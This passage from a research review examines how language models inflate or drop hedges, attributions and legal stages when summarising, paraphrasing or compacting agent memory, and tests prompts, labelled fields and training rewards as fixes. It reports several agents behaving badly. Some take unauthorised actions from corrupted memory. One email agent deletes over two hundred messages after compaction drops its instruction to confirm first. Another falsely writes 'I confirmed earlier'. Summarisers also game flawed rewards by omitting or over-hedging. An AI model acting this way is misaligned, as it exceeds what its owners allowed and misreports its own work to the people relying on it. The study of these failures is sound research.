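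This differs from a lost hedge because the record was accurate when the system wrote it. The agent needed a reason to check whether it was still true. Kwon says the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but the mem0 example includes a date, "around June 19, 2026". In the LangMem example, Alice was promoted "last week", which becomes false as time passes unless someone updates it.

Updating a stored memory also creates errors. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested seven models on histories in which permissions change. In one, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows this to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model updating the memory mistook this category label for permission, and the agent ordered refreshments.

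Agents took 1.3% of the requested unauthorised actions when a model had written the memory in one go from the full history, and 14.9% when the model had updated it piece by piece, seeing only the previous version and the newest messages. Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase radiology sentences, which drifted for a similar reason, since the models worked from the latest paraphrase without access to the original.

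Cerruti and colleagues also ran the cleanest test of whether the record causes the bad decision. When structured records wrongly showed an action as permitted, agents carried it out in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the records, agents did so in one of 390 trials. The cases are synthetic and deliberately tricky, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary offices, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on how common the errors are.

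### A second source

In Kwon's access task, the bad decisions stopped when the agent could also see a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer. Three models each decided all 30 of their requests correctly, without referring any to a person. A system that checks important records against their source can therefore tolerate some bad records.

The test was easy, though, because the directory was always right, and the prompt described it as authoritative and included an instruction to verify the record against it. The result shows that agents will follow a reliable source when they have one, but the test didn't measure whether they can choose between two doubtful records.

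The second source also has to be independent of the first. If one agent reads "Alice is an admin" in a shared memory and writes it back in different words, the memory will appear to have two sources for the claim when both entries come from one. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that share a memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, a model answering from the memory alone repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. Adding the memory tool mem0 removed many duplicates but left the false claims in place.

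### Summaries in the middle of a task

Compaction can also change the status of an agent's own conclusions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent had to stop stray line breaks from appearing in text copied from a terminal program. The agent had worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function, but the software compacted the session history before the agent built anything. The researchers restarted the session from that point 35 times, using the software's standard summary.

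In 26 of the 35 summaries, the model stated as fact that the copy function was out of reach, the opposite of what the agent had concluded. This happened partly because the summariser wasn't shown the private reasoning in which the agent had made its decision. Some agents then treated the summary's claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed.

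The agent returned to its original plan in 13 of the 35 runs with compaction, compared with all 15 runs without it. But a more negative summary didn't clearly make failure more likely, and several agents overturned a negative summary by rereading the program's code, which gave them a second source. The agent reread the relevant file in all 13 successful runs, but also in 13 of the 22 unsuccessful ones. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, didn't return to the plan in any of 20 runs. The study examined one session closely, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

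Min and Chen looked for the same kind of damage across 90 tasks, each run three times. They could trace 35 failed runs, and in 29 of these the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary. The agent's observations supported only 4 of those 29 entries. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

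Losing a condition like that can do more damage than losing a hedge. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the first summary of a programming task dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 case in which an email agent's owner had told it to confirm before acting. Compaction removed that instruction, and the agent deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

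## Can instructions, formats and automatic checks reduce the loss?

Instructions and storage formats both help, but much of the loss remains. Even with the best instructions Belem and colleagues tried, models changed the certainty of about 40% of scientific sentences. Recording a claim's status in a labelled field made that status about 15 percentage points more likely to survive heavy compression. There is less evidence that checking and repairing text afterwards helps, and the one repair step tested on AI memory notes did not.

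### Telling the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. The instructions were "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." The table shows averages over five models.

| Instructions added | Paraphrases changed | Of all paraphrases, inflated | Of all paraphrases, deflated | News rewrites changed |
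|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 26.7% | 23.9% | 64.3% |
| The first two | 42.8% | 24.6% | 18.2% | 47.3% |
| All three | 40.1% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 41.9% |

In the paraphrases, the third instruction cut inflation by about 5 points but raised deflation by 2.5, so the total barely changed. Models now erred about equally often in each direction. Belem and colleagues conclude that such prompting "rebalances errors rather than preventing them".

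That would happen if the instruction made the model more cautious in general but didn't make it compare each rewrite with its source. A more cautious model keeps some hedges it would have dropped, but it also changes some cases of "show" to "suggest". Overstatements and understatements then cancel out in an average over many sentences, but someone reading a single sentence can still be misled.

Still, "rebalances" understates the instructions' effect on news rewrites. The share of them with changes fell by a third, ending close to the share for paraphrases after starting 14 points higher. The instructions therefore removed most of the extra distortion that came with asking for journalism.

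The paraphrasing prompt's rule against copying phrases conflicts with the third instruction, because the safest way to preserve "may" is to copy it. Dropping the rule might help more than adding another instruction. Most of the remaining changes are probably slight, as they were without the instructions.

### Asking for accuracy

A more general request for accuracy can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and it made no significant difference overall. The other said "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", and it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, such as one that drops the group studied or moves a result into the present tense (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

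The table shows Peters and Chin-Yee's results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 contained a generalised conclusion to begin with.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

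Averaged over the six models, the share rose from 52.5% with the simple prompt to 64.3% with the accuracy prompt. This relative increase of about a fifth sounds smaller than a doubling of the odds. DeepSeek alone accounts for more than half of the increase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with the accuracy prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this. Another explanation accounts for why the prompt didn't help, but not for why it did harm. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is not inaccurate in the ordinary sense, so an instruction to avoid inaccuracies doesn't require a model to write "lowered blood pressure in 200 adults" instead.

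Even Belem and colleagues' first two instructions, which were about as general as the accuracy prompt, reduced distortion, so the two studies seem to conflict. The most likely explanation is that Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the claims were, while Belem and colleagues measured how certain they were. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may", so an accuracy prompt could make models both hedge more and generalise more.

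The tasks also differed, with one study using single sentences and the other whole abstracts. Differences between models may matter too, but they are hard to assess because Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, and Belem and colleagues averaged its results with those of the other models. Scoring one set of summaries on both measures would show how much of the conflict is real.

Recent models may weaken claims when asked for accuracy. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They counted the qualifications that models added without support from the paragraph, such as a remark that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. Models asked only to polish the text added almost none. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra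 softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did for peer review, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for peer review.

Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, although most of the added qualifications were redundant. In a summary, though, even a justified retraction would be an error unless the text made clear whose view it was. Liao and colleagues tested revision, not summarising, so their rates don't apply to summaries. But their result suggests that telling a model to "be accurate" can lead it to judge whether a claim is true. A prompt for a summary should instead ask the model to match the source, and should explicitly name hedges, attributions and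 legal stages.

### Labelled fields and bracketed wording

Another approach is to change how people or programs write the source notes, so that a claim's standing is harder to lose. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon tested this on short notes of the kind that AI agents store as memory. Each of 60 claims appeared in two forms with the same content:

- **Labelled:** "The patient is allergic to penicillin", followed by the line "SOURCE: the patient's adult son" and the line "CERTAINTY: reported, not confirmed against records".
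- **Bracketed:** "The patient is allergic to penicillin (per the patient's adult son; reported, not confirmed against records)".

A model then compressed the note along with unrelated ones, such as a note that Priya owns the billing service. It had to fit eight notes into 25 words or, in a harder version, 12. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether that text preserved the claim's status.

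With Claude Haiku 4.5, the claim's standing survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. The gain was spread across many claims. On Haiku, labels did better than brackets for 37 claims and worse for 2, and on Sonnet they did better for 30 and worse for 8, with the rest tied.

These rates look low partly because they count a claim that the model left out as a failure. Haiku's results at the 25-word limit separate the outcomes:

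| Form of the note | Kept with its standing | Stored as plain fact | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Bracketed | 21% | 28% | 52% |

Of the claims that remained in the compressed text, about 20% of the labelled ones were stated as plain facts, compared with 57% of the bracketed ones. The difference was small when Kwon allowed more room, because the model didn't need to discard much.

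### A result that ten claims got wrong

Kwon first ran the experiment on ten claims, all about office projects. At the same two word limits, labels improved each model's results by only 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance. An earlier draft concluded that the effect disappeared when the analysis treated each claim as a single observation, and that labels helped Haiku but not Sonnet. Kwon withdrew both conclusions after testing 60 claims from medicine, news, scheduling and other subjects, where labels improved Sonnet's results by 15.3 points.

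Kwon wrote the other 50 claims after seeing the first ten fail, which could have biased the results. To address this, Kwon wrote 60 more and published a prediction and a rule for judging it before running anything. On Haiku, the standing survived in 28.6% of labelled notes and 13.1% of bracketed ones, almost the same gap as before. Claims written by someone else would be better evidence, but the replication rules out the possibility that Kwon chose these claims because they had worked.

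### What makes the labels work?

The labelled notes averaged 115 characters, against 103 for the bracketed notes. To test whether length explained the gain, Kwon added the empty sentence "Filed with the rest." to the bracketed notes, which brought them to 125. The padding made no difference on Haiku. On Sonnet, it lowered retention by 10.3 points when a model judged the results, but raised it by 5.8 when a checker based on word lists did. Kwon reasonably claims only that extra length doesn't help.

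Further versions of the notes separated the other changes. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to retention.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels to unlabelled separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Turning the unbracketed phrases into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |

Full sentences helped more than any other change on Haiku but hardly helped on Sonnet. Labels helped on both models according to the model judge, but the word-list checker found almost no benefit. That is expected, because the checker doesn't count "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a sign of doubt. Two models from one company are too few to predict which change would help most on a third.

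Notes that gave the source and certainty in full sentences, such as "This came from her son. It is unconfirmed.", did about as well as labelled ones on both models. People reading the notes may prefer full sentences, but a program can check labels with simple rules. For example, the SOURCE line can't be empty if the source text names a speaker, and the CERTAINTY line can't be "asserted" if the text contains a hedge on the program's list. A rumour labelled as fact will still pass if its wording isn't on that list.

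Labels worked worst when claimants disagreed. Three of the six claims whose scores fell most with labels had conflicting sources. One claim was that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, and its SOURCE line read "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". A single line has to fit both claimants into one phrase, which is as easy to distort as a bracketed aside. Across all seven claims with conflicting sources, labels still raised Haiku's score by 12 points but didn't improve Sonnet's. This is a serious weakness for news, where an accusation usually comes with a denial. Kwon suggests giving each claimant a separate slot but hasn't tested it.

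### Repairing text afterwards

Before the main experiment, Kwon tried to repair notes that no longer showed whether a claim was alleged, possible or confirmed. A checker compared each note with its source, and a model then restored whatever was missing. This changed eight of ten notes and increased the text the model had to read by 23.4%, but it changed none of the final verdicts.

The repairs failed because another compression followed. The model typically restored an attribution in brackets, such as "(per informal report)", and the next step deleted it again. The claim's standing survived in three of the four notes where the model had restored it as a labelled line, but in none of the four where it had used brackets. Eight notes are too few to prove anything, but they gave Kwon the idea for the larger experiment. They also suggest that a check should cover the text that people or agents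 will read, rather than a draft that software will shorten again.

Automatic repair also needs a reliable checker. FACTWASH raises false alarms, so Kwon recommends that people review flagged records instead of letting the software block them. An optional part of the tool uses a model to check whether the source supports each stored statement, in order to catch added events such as a conviction in place of a charge. This check found only 8 of 27 invented or inferred records, and 6 of its 14 flags were wrong.

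### Choosing among several drafts

Software could generate several summaries and reject those that change whether a claim is alleged, possible or confirmed, instead of repairing a single summary. Belem and colleagues propose this but haven't tried it.

The closest test, in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), covers factual errors in general. It sampled several summaries and used an automatic metric to choose one. Choosing with a metric called FIZZ raised the average score on a second metric, FENICE, from 45.7 to 64.7, while the summaries' word overlap with human-written ones hardly changed. With a different drafting method that produced better summaries to start with, the FENICE score rose only from 55.8 to 58.6. FIZZ and FENICE are both entailment metrics, so they may miss a dropped "alleged".

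The same experiments also tested choosing the draft most similar to all the others. This makes sense for filtering out invented details, which tend to vary from draft to draft, but it could lose more hedges. If six of eight drafts drop "may", the chosen draft probably will too.

Comparing each draft with the source is more promising. If each draft had an independent 40% chance of changing the claim's certainty, all four drafts in a set would change it 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The real failure rate would be higher, because a model gets some sentences wrong in every draft and the judge also makes mistakes. Checking four drafts would take eight comparisons if the judge saw each draft and the source in both orders.

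The judge would have to reject drafts that understate a claim's certainty as well as those that overstate it. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions written to address a reviewer's concerns, and lower scores when only the added qualifications were removed. A judge asked only to pick the best draft might therefore choose the one with the most unnecessary hedges. If every draft fails, the software could quote the source sentence with its attribution.

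### A news summary written from a table

A model can also use labelled fields for news. In this invented example, a model reads a long article about a ferry that sank and fills in this table before summarizing it. The last column is for any source that disputes the claim.

| Claim | Claimant | Stage or certainty | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passengers died in the sinking | The newspaper | Confirmed | Nobody |
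| The ferry company's former safety manager falsified inspection records before the sinking | Prosecutors | Charged | The manager |
| The directors told her to sign the records | Her lawyer | Alleged | The company |
| The chief engineer was arrested | Nobody | Warrant issued | Nobody |
| A corroded plate caused the sinking | Accident investigators | Possible | Nobody |

The model then writes the summary from the table under three rules. It must name the claimant unless the newspaper itself vouches for the claim, it must use the recorded stage or certainty, and it must include any denial:

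> Prosecutors have charged a ferry company's former safety manager with falsifying inspection records before a sinking that killed three passengers. She denies the charge. Her lawyer says the directors told her to sign, which the company denies. A court has issued a warrant for the chief engineer's arrest. Investigators say a corroded plate may have caused the sinking.

A summary that used only the first column might read:

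> A ferry company's former safety manager falsified inspection records before a sinking that killed three passengers. The directors told her to sign. The chief engineer has been arrested. A corroded plate caused the sinking.

The faithful version has 58 words and the other has 34, so preserving the status of every claim makes the summary 71% longer. Eleven of the 24 extra words are in the second sentence, which has to include two denials and mention a lawyer. The warrant adds five words, and "Investigators say" and "may have" together add four.

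The average sentence also grows from 8.5 words to 14.5, and the second sentence takes some effort to follow. In a small study by Liao and colleagues, human readers found heavily qualified text harder to read. Many of the qualifications in that study were redundant, while each one here adds information. A busy reader may still find the flat version more pleasant.

If there is room for only 34 words, the better choice is to drop whole claims:

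> Prosecutors have charged a ferry company's former safety manager with falsifying inspection records before a sinking that killed three passengers. She denies it. A court has issued a warrant for the chief engineer's arrest.

This is exactly as long as the flat version. It leaves out the directors and the corroded plate, but it doesn't present the manager's guilt or the engineer's arrest as fact.

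The closest test of this procedure is a pilot in which Kwon had a model write its notes in labelled fields and then compress them into prose. Seven of ten notes had no errors after compression, compared with three of ten without the fields. The sample is too small to rely on, and it consisted of memory notes rather than news articles. The method also depends on an accurate table, because if the model wrongly enters "arrested" for the engineer, the summary will repeat the error. But an editor can check the table's five rows against the article before the model writes the summary, and the legal stages come from a short, fixed list, so a program can check them much more easily than hedges.

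## Does training cause the inflation, and can training reduce it?

Preference training, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's answers, is a plausible cause of inflation, but the evidence for it comes mainly from question answering. Researchers have tested three other explanations on rewriting tasks, and none fully accounts for the effect. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to preserve whether a source's claims are alleged, possible or confirmed, so it is unknown whether such training would work.

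### Causes tested on rewriting

A shorter text has less room for words like "may", so models might inflate claims simply by cutting. Belem and colleagues fitted a regression to predict which rewrites would sound more certain than their sources, accounting for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and which model wrote the text. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate (a coefficient of −0.96), but asking for news still increased inflation among rewrites of similar length (0.74). The coefficients use different units, so they don't show which factor matters more. These results, and the inflation in rewrites as long as their sources, show that shortening is one cause among several.

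Models often use more certain wording by default, which suggests that they learned this tendency in training. They usually choose each word partly at random, and that randomness could also cause inflation. But when Belem and colleagues removed it with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), in which the model always takes the most likely next word, certainty distortion (CD) rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, mostly through inflation.

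There is fairly good evidence that models don't change the strength of claims mainly because they agree or disagree with them. Belem and colleagues asked each model whether it supported or opposed each scientific finding, and how certain it was. They combined the answers into one score and compared it with the direction and size of the changes in the rewrites. If models strengthened the claims they agreed with and weakened the rest, the correlation would be positive, but it was close to zero and slightly negative (a Kendall's tau of about −0.1). However, a model's answers about a claim may not capture everything that influences its wording.

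### Habits learned from journalism and reference summaries

Models may have learned that science news sounds confident. Belem and colleagues point out that science journalists often remove hedges, while radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. This would explain why asking for news increased CD and why radiology sentences changed less. It doesn't explain why models also inflated findings they were only asked to paraphrase.

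The models also changed certainty much more often than the science journalists did, which copying the journalists' average habits can't explain. Perhaps models asked to write for *The New York Times* exaggerate journalistic style by putting its most recognisable features in every sentence. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with journalism in its training data and one without, and have both rewrite the same findings.

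Summarisers can also learn by imitating reference summaries written by people. If the references leave out "prosecutors said", the model will learn to leave it out too. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports that articles in XSum, a widely used news collection, average about 430 words and their reference summaries 23. So much compression makes lost attributions likely, but the lengths don't show how often they occur. Someone would have to label the claims in the articles and references as alleged, possible or confirmed, then check whether models trained on the worst references inflate claims the most.

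### Does preference training reward confidence?

Developers train a base model to predict text, and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model should learn to sound confident.

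Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the training stage at which this inflation appears. They gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of GPT-3, one from each stage, and to LLaMA-2 models before and after the later stages, and prompted the models to express how certain they were. Before RLHF, the models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, but afterward the pattern reversed.

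Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities. They gave it only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's", so the scores depended on the wording, not on whether the answer was right. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

The preference datasets used to train this reward model show a much smaller bias. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Part of that gap may exist because writers who don't know the answer are more likely both to hedge and to be wrong, rather than because raters dislike hedging. One of the four datasets contained summaries, but the percentages are for all four combined.

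The reward model's scores are also consistent with only some of the inflation in rewriting. Plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so training on these scores would make a model more likely to drop "may", but not to change "show" to "prove".

Newer reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one from the 2024 study. When correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy in preferring them to wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

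Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model produced a score. This improved accuracy on hedged correct answers and had little effect on a general benchmark.

However, they want a reward model to score a direct correct answer at least as highly as a hedged one, which is the wrong standard for summaries. A reward model can't determine whether a summary should contain "may" without comparing the summary with the source.

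Correcting one bias can also create another, which is the subject of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalised long answers, even correct ones, after their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. Training a language model on those scores would make it more likely to cut hedges.

Preference training can also make models hedge more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which describes images, on pairs of descriptions rated by a language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected texts. Afterwards, LLaVA used "appears to be" and similar phrases 2.1 times as often, and "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) also lists excessive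 hedging as one way that summarisers exploit flawed rewards. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce hedging, depending on what the raters reward.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters' preference for confident, widely applicable answers may also explain why models generalise scientific findings, but they didn't test this. None of these experiments compared how models rewrite a text before and after preference training.

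*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, compared released versions of four open models from different stages of training. Training after the base stage made all four more likely to agree with a view the user had stated. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a view rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage.

A researcher could give Belem and colleagues' sentences to the same versions and see at which stage of training inflation appears. If the base models inflate claims as often as the finished ones, preference training is not the main cause. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so they would need a few example paraphrases in the prompt. The researcher should give every version the same examples, since they could teach a model to keep hedges.

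### Teaching a model to express its own doubts

Belem and colleagues propose two kinds of training to reduce inflation, but tested neither. The first trains a model to imitate rewrites that preserve certainty, and the second uses preference training or reinforcement learning to penalise changes to it.

The most relevant experiment taught models to express their own uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It builds its training data from the model's own answers:

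1. The model answers each trivia question ten times.
2. A program estimates the model's confidence in an answer from the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
3. A table converts that share into a phrase. For example, 0.40 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.70 "likely", and anything above 0.90 "certain".
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the results, so that it learns to add a suitable phrase without repeating these steps.

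To score a response, Eikema and colleagues compare how decisive each claim sounds, D, with the model's confidence in it, C, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |D − C|.

They then average the scores across levels of confidence, so a model can't do well just by sounding sure about easy questions. A score of 1 means the wording always matches the confidence, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

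OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics chip. When the method made results worse, it was mostly because the model hedged answers it was confident about.

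This is good evidence that training can change when a model hedges, and that it works better than asking the model to hedge. But the method matches hedges to the model's confidence, while a summary's hedges have to match its source. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may prevent strokes", and a model summarises it ten times, always writing that the drug prevents strokes. Because the ten summaries agree, the method would produce the training sentence "It is certain that the drug prevents strokes." That sentence expresses the model's confidence accurately, but it is a worse summary of the paper than the ones the model wrote before.

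*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also trains models to match their wording to their own confidence, so it has the same limitation. Eikema and colleagues tested only question answering and left summarising to future work.

Their recipe could be adapted by letting C stand for the certainty expressed in the source, but converting the source's wording into a number and then back into a phrase would be risky. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to describe predictions using a fixed list of phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models often used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. Giving them the exact figures, so that they only had to choose the words, didn't solve the problem. A summariser that copies "likely"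 from its source avoids the conversion.

### Training summarisers to be faithful

Other researchers train summarisers to match their sources, but they target factual errors in general. Ye and colleagues generate two nearly identical summaries of each article and score both with two automatic metrics, one for similarity to the source and one for entailment. They use the pair for DPO training only if both metrics score the same summary higher. They report better factual consistency in all four models they trained.

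Pairs of nearly identical summaries would suit a training method for standing, because two summaries that differ only in the word "allegedly" isolate what the model should learn. But these metrics are poor at identifying the better summary in such a pair. They may give both almost the same score, and Ye and colleagues' method keeps only which score is higher, so a meaningless difference counts as much as a large one. Requiring two metrics to agree removes errors that only one makes, but it doesn't help if neither is sensitive to hedges.

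Changing how a model picks its words seems to improve factual consistency but worsen certainty distortion, so a fix for one may not fix the other. In Ye and colleagues' tests on XSum, a small LLaMA model scored 83.6 on a factual consistency metric with greedy decoding and 67.3 with random sampling. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding made certainty distortion worse, though they used different models and tasks.

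Some rewards are not designed to check whether a claim is alleged, possible or confirmed. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a summariser whose reward checked named entities, such as people and places, against the source. "Netanyahu arrested" would score well on that check even if the source called the arrest only a possibility, because the name is correct.

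Reports of fewer hallucinations are also hard to apply here. *MaxIM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that update a summary as they read, rewarding them for staying grounded in the text. It reports substantially fewer hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) changed DPO to discourage confident hallucinations, which fell 5.3% on one set of preferences, from 1,718 to 1,627. A model can improve on both measures and still drop "may", because deleting a hedge doesn't add any content.

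### A training test

A proper test needs source texts that differ only in standing. Here are five versions of one sentence from an invented article about a town's water supply:

- **Confirmed:** "Laboratory tests found lead in the reservoir."
- **Probable:** "Inspectors said the reservoir probably contains lead."
- **Alleged:** "A residents' group says the reservoir contains lead."
- **Left open:** "Inspectors are testing the reservoir for lead."
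- **Denied:** "Laboratory tests found no lead in the reservoir."

The rest of the article stays the same, so the model can't infer the right wording from the topic. A second set of articles would vary the legal stage, with a warrant in one version and an arrest, a charge or a conviction in the others.

These articles also provide preference pairs that favor neither confident nor cautious wording overall. Take the summaries "The reservoir contains lead" and "Residents say the reservoir contains lead". The first is better for the confirmed version of the article, and the second is better for the alleged version. If the training data includes both cases equally often, a model gains nothing by always choosing the same style, so it has to use the source.

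The summaries must be short enough that the model has to leave something out. Kwon's first attempt to compare ways of writing memory notes found no difference because the notes averaged 60 characters, which left the model nothing to cut. The "compressed" versions were longer, averaging 90 characters.

The test should also use kinds of text that the model didn't train on. For example, a model trained on court reports and scientific papers could be tested on hospital notes and office emails. It may fail to carry over what it learned about hedges if "probably" means different things in its answers about, say, history and medicine. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give a reason to expect this. They measured how confident 13 models were, on average, when they used each hedge in answers to 11 sets of questions. For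 GPT-5, the averages from one set predicted its confidence on new questions from the same set with an error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error rose to 0.26 on other sets.

To find out whether any improvement comes from the new training, the researchers should compare three models: the original with the best available prompt, a copy trained for general faithfulness with Ye and colleagues' method, and a copy trained to preserve standing. They should report inflation, deflation and omission separately for each.

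### How the wrong reward teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose an article makes ten important claims, of which six are allegations and four are confirmed facts. Let I be the number of claims that a summary inflates, D the number it deflates and O the number it omits. A reward that covers all three is

R = 1 − (I + D + wO) / 10,

where w is the cost of omitting a claim compared with misstating it. The table scores four possible summaries with this reward and with two simpler ones.

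| Summary | I | D | O | Penalise inflation only | Penalise inflation and deflation | Penalise all three (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States three allegations as facts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hedges every claim | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Omits every allegation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Inflates one claim and deflates another | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last summary is the most useful, but a reward that penalises only inflation ranks it below two bad ones. A model trained on that reward would learn to hedge everything or leave out anything risky. Penalising deflation as well removes the incentive to hedge everything, but a summary that leaves out the risky claims still gets full marks. The useful summary ranks first only when the reward also penalises omissions, and in this example w has to be more than one third.

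The choice of w also determines how high the risk of misstating a claim can be before the model should omit it. If the model has a probability p of misstating the claim, the expected penalty is p for including it and w for omitting it, so including it is better only when p is less than w. With w at 0.5, the model would include an accusation that it had a 40% chance of misstating. A newspaper might want a lower w for accusations against named people, so that the model includes them only when the risk of misstating them is small.

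A false accusation usually does more harm than an unnecessary "allegedly", which is a reason to penalise inflation more heavily than deflation. If the penalty for inflation were three times as large, a model would minimise its expected penalty by hedging any claim to which it assigned less than a 75% chance of being confirmed by the source. That threshold may be right for crime reports, but it would produce many needless hedges elsewhere.

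The training articles matter as much as the formula. If every claim in them were an allegation, a model could hedge everything without penalty, because there would be no plain facts for it to understate.

Models have already learned to omit things this way. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write detailed image captions, with another model scoring each caption from 0 to 10. Invented details soon became rarer, but the captions also became much shorter and left out more of the picture. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on one clinical score improved only that score and produced very short reports.

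*ClaimDiff-RL* replaced the overall score with a list of specific errors. The judge compares the caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and records the type of error and how serious it is. Hedging counts as an error when the image is clear. A further penalty multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, n − f)),

where n is the number of vague phrases in the caption, f is the number allowed for its length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The new rewards kept captions longer and allowed the researchers to choose a balance between invented and missing details.

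A summariser would need a different version of that penalty. A summary of an article full of allegations should attribute them, so the penalty should count only hedges that have no counterpart in the source. The list of important claims should also come from the article alone. If it came from the summary, a summary could avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Belem and colleagues' judge sometimes rated a rewrite as more or less certain than its source when the two were meant to be equal. Training against that judge would teach a model to avoid wording that triggers those ratings, which could raise its reward without improving its summaries. The final evaluation therefore needs a different judge and some human ratings. Another model from the same company may not be different enough. When Kwon rescored 1,941 stored memories with a single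 judge, 98% of the verdicts stayed the same, but all the judges were Claude models and could have shared biases.

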